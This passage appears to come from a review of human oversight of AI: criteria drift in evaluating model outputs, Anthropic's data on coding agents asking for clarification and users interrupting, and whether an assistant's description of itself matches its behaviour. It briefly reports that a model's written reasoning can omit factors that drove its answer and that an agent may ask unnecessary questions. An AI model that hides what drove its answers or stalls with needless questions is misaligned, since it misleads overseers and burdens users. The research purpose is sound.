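The researchers tested EvalGen on two tasks, choosing the criteria and grading the outputs themselves. The first was to extract information from medical conversations without revealing personal details. With 16 grades, EvalGen produced three checks that caught about 9 of the 27 bad outputs (a coverage of 0.33) and rejected about 6 of the 57 good ones (a false failure rate of 0.10). Their score was 0.48, the same as for SPADE, an automatic method that had all 84 grades and needed five checks.

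On the second task, writing product descriptions, EvalGen's checks scored 0.66 and SPADE's scored 0.54. EvalGen's caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions but rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. Choosing the criteria by hand produced a smaller set of checks that was at least as good, but neither set was reliable enough to use without supervision.

Nine practitioners then spent up to 40 minutes each using EvalGen to check how well a model had identified well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched their own. Participants were less sure that the finished checks agreed with their grades, rating this agreement 3.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, with individual ratings from 1 to 6. Four wanted to grade each criterion separately, since a thumbs-down doesn't show which one an output has failed.

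The best-known finding is what Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade. Participants added rules, reinterpreted existing ones and changed earlier grades. One of the two participants who graded before choosing criteria found rules that weren't in the original instructions. Another, who had started with the criteria, thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

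This resembles concept evolution in labelling, but some of the new criteria depended on the particular mistakes the model had made. A moderator who checks automatic replies to members might not think to forbid repeating an insult until a reply repeats one. The moderator then has to review every reply approved earlier, because EvalGen would otherwise count a check that enforces the new rule as mistaken whenever it contradicts an old grade.

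A study of nine people, each in one session, can show that criteria drift happens, but not how often it happens or how long it lasts. No larger replication seems to have appeared. The closest later evidence is in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), where the criteria people used to evaluate language models' answers also drifted over three rounds. The evaluators merged several criteria into a few general impressions and favoured long answers with many references, even when the references were irrelevant. Some criteria drift may therefore be for the worse.

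Later tools make the criteria easier to revise. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets people test and refine a criterion on a few examples before applying it to a large set. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which helps people develop scoring rules by comparing outputs that received the same score with those that received different ones. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which experts revise a model's draft criteria once. Sharing the revised criteria increased agreement among people, but a single revision can't include rules that people discover later.

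### How often coding agents ask and people interrupt

Coding agents show how people and models share control in everyday work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits code and runs commands. By default, the agent needs the user's approval for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt it at any time.

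In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more as tasks became more complex, but its requests for clarification increased faster. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but interrupted it more:

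| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | more than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | about 9% |

Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt an agent during a turn (its work from one user message until it next stops), because they can refuse the next step. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving individual actions to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who keep using the tool for hundreds of sessions may have worked differently from the start.

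These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
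| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of the interruptions supplied context or a correction, so an agent that treated every interruption as a sign of a mistake would often be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may also ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude itself classified the sessions, and the results cover one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026.

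Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

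Knowledge of the task therefore seems to help people direct an agent, as it helped people benefit from explanations in the experiment by Ghai and colleagues. But Claude judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert.

### When an assistant describes what it has understood

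Suppose the assistant tells the moderator, "You want me to hide threats and leave banter alone," and the moderator agrees. The agreement confirms that the sentence matches the moderator's intention, but not that the assistant will hide a threat like "I know which bus you take home". Popordanoska and colleagues could measure how closely their rule summaries matched the model, whereas there is no such measure of how closely an assistant's description of itself matches its behaviour.

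Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when the explanation doesn't reveal what the recommendation was based on. They cite evidence that even the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can omit factors that influenced the answer.

A model may also fail to apply a criterion it has been given, even if it can repeat that criterion perfectly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this with automatic grading of 1,000 health conversations. The researchers kept each response the same but reversed the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict changed for only 17 percent of responses written by Gemma and 32 percent of those written by LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not enough to explain such low rates.

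Asking the user to approve each action doesn't solve the problem if the user doesn't read the requests. Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests are a burden, and that passing a decision to a person is ineffective if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it. Anthropic's figures show how often people turn on automatic approval, but not how carefully those who approve actions manually read the requests, so it's hard to say how much protection manual approval provides.

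The assistant's description is a useful request to inspect if it comes with behaviour the moderator can check. The moderator could choose 20 messages, including veiled threats and banter, and write down what the description implies for each. The assistant should then sort them in a new conversation that contains the moderator's policy but not the description, which could influence its answers. If the assistant departs from its description on 10 percent of such messages, a test of 20 has an 88 percent chance of revealing at least one discrepancy. The moderator could also reverse part of the policy and see whether the relevant answers change.
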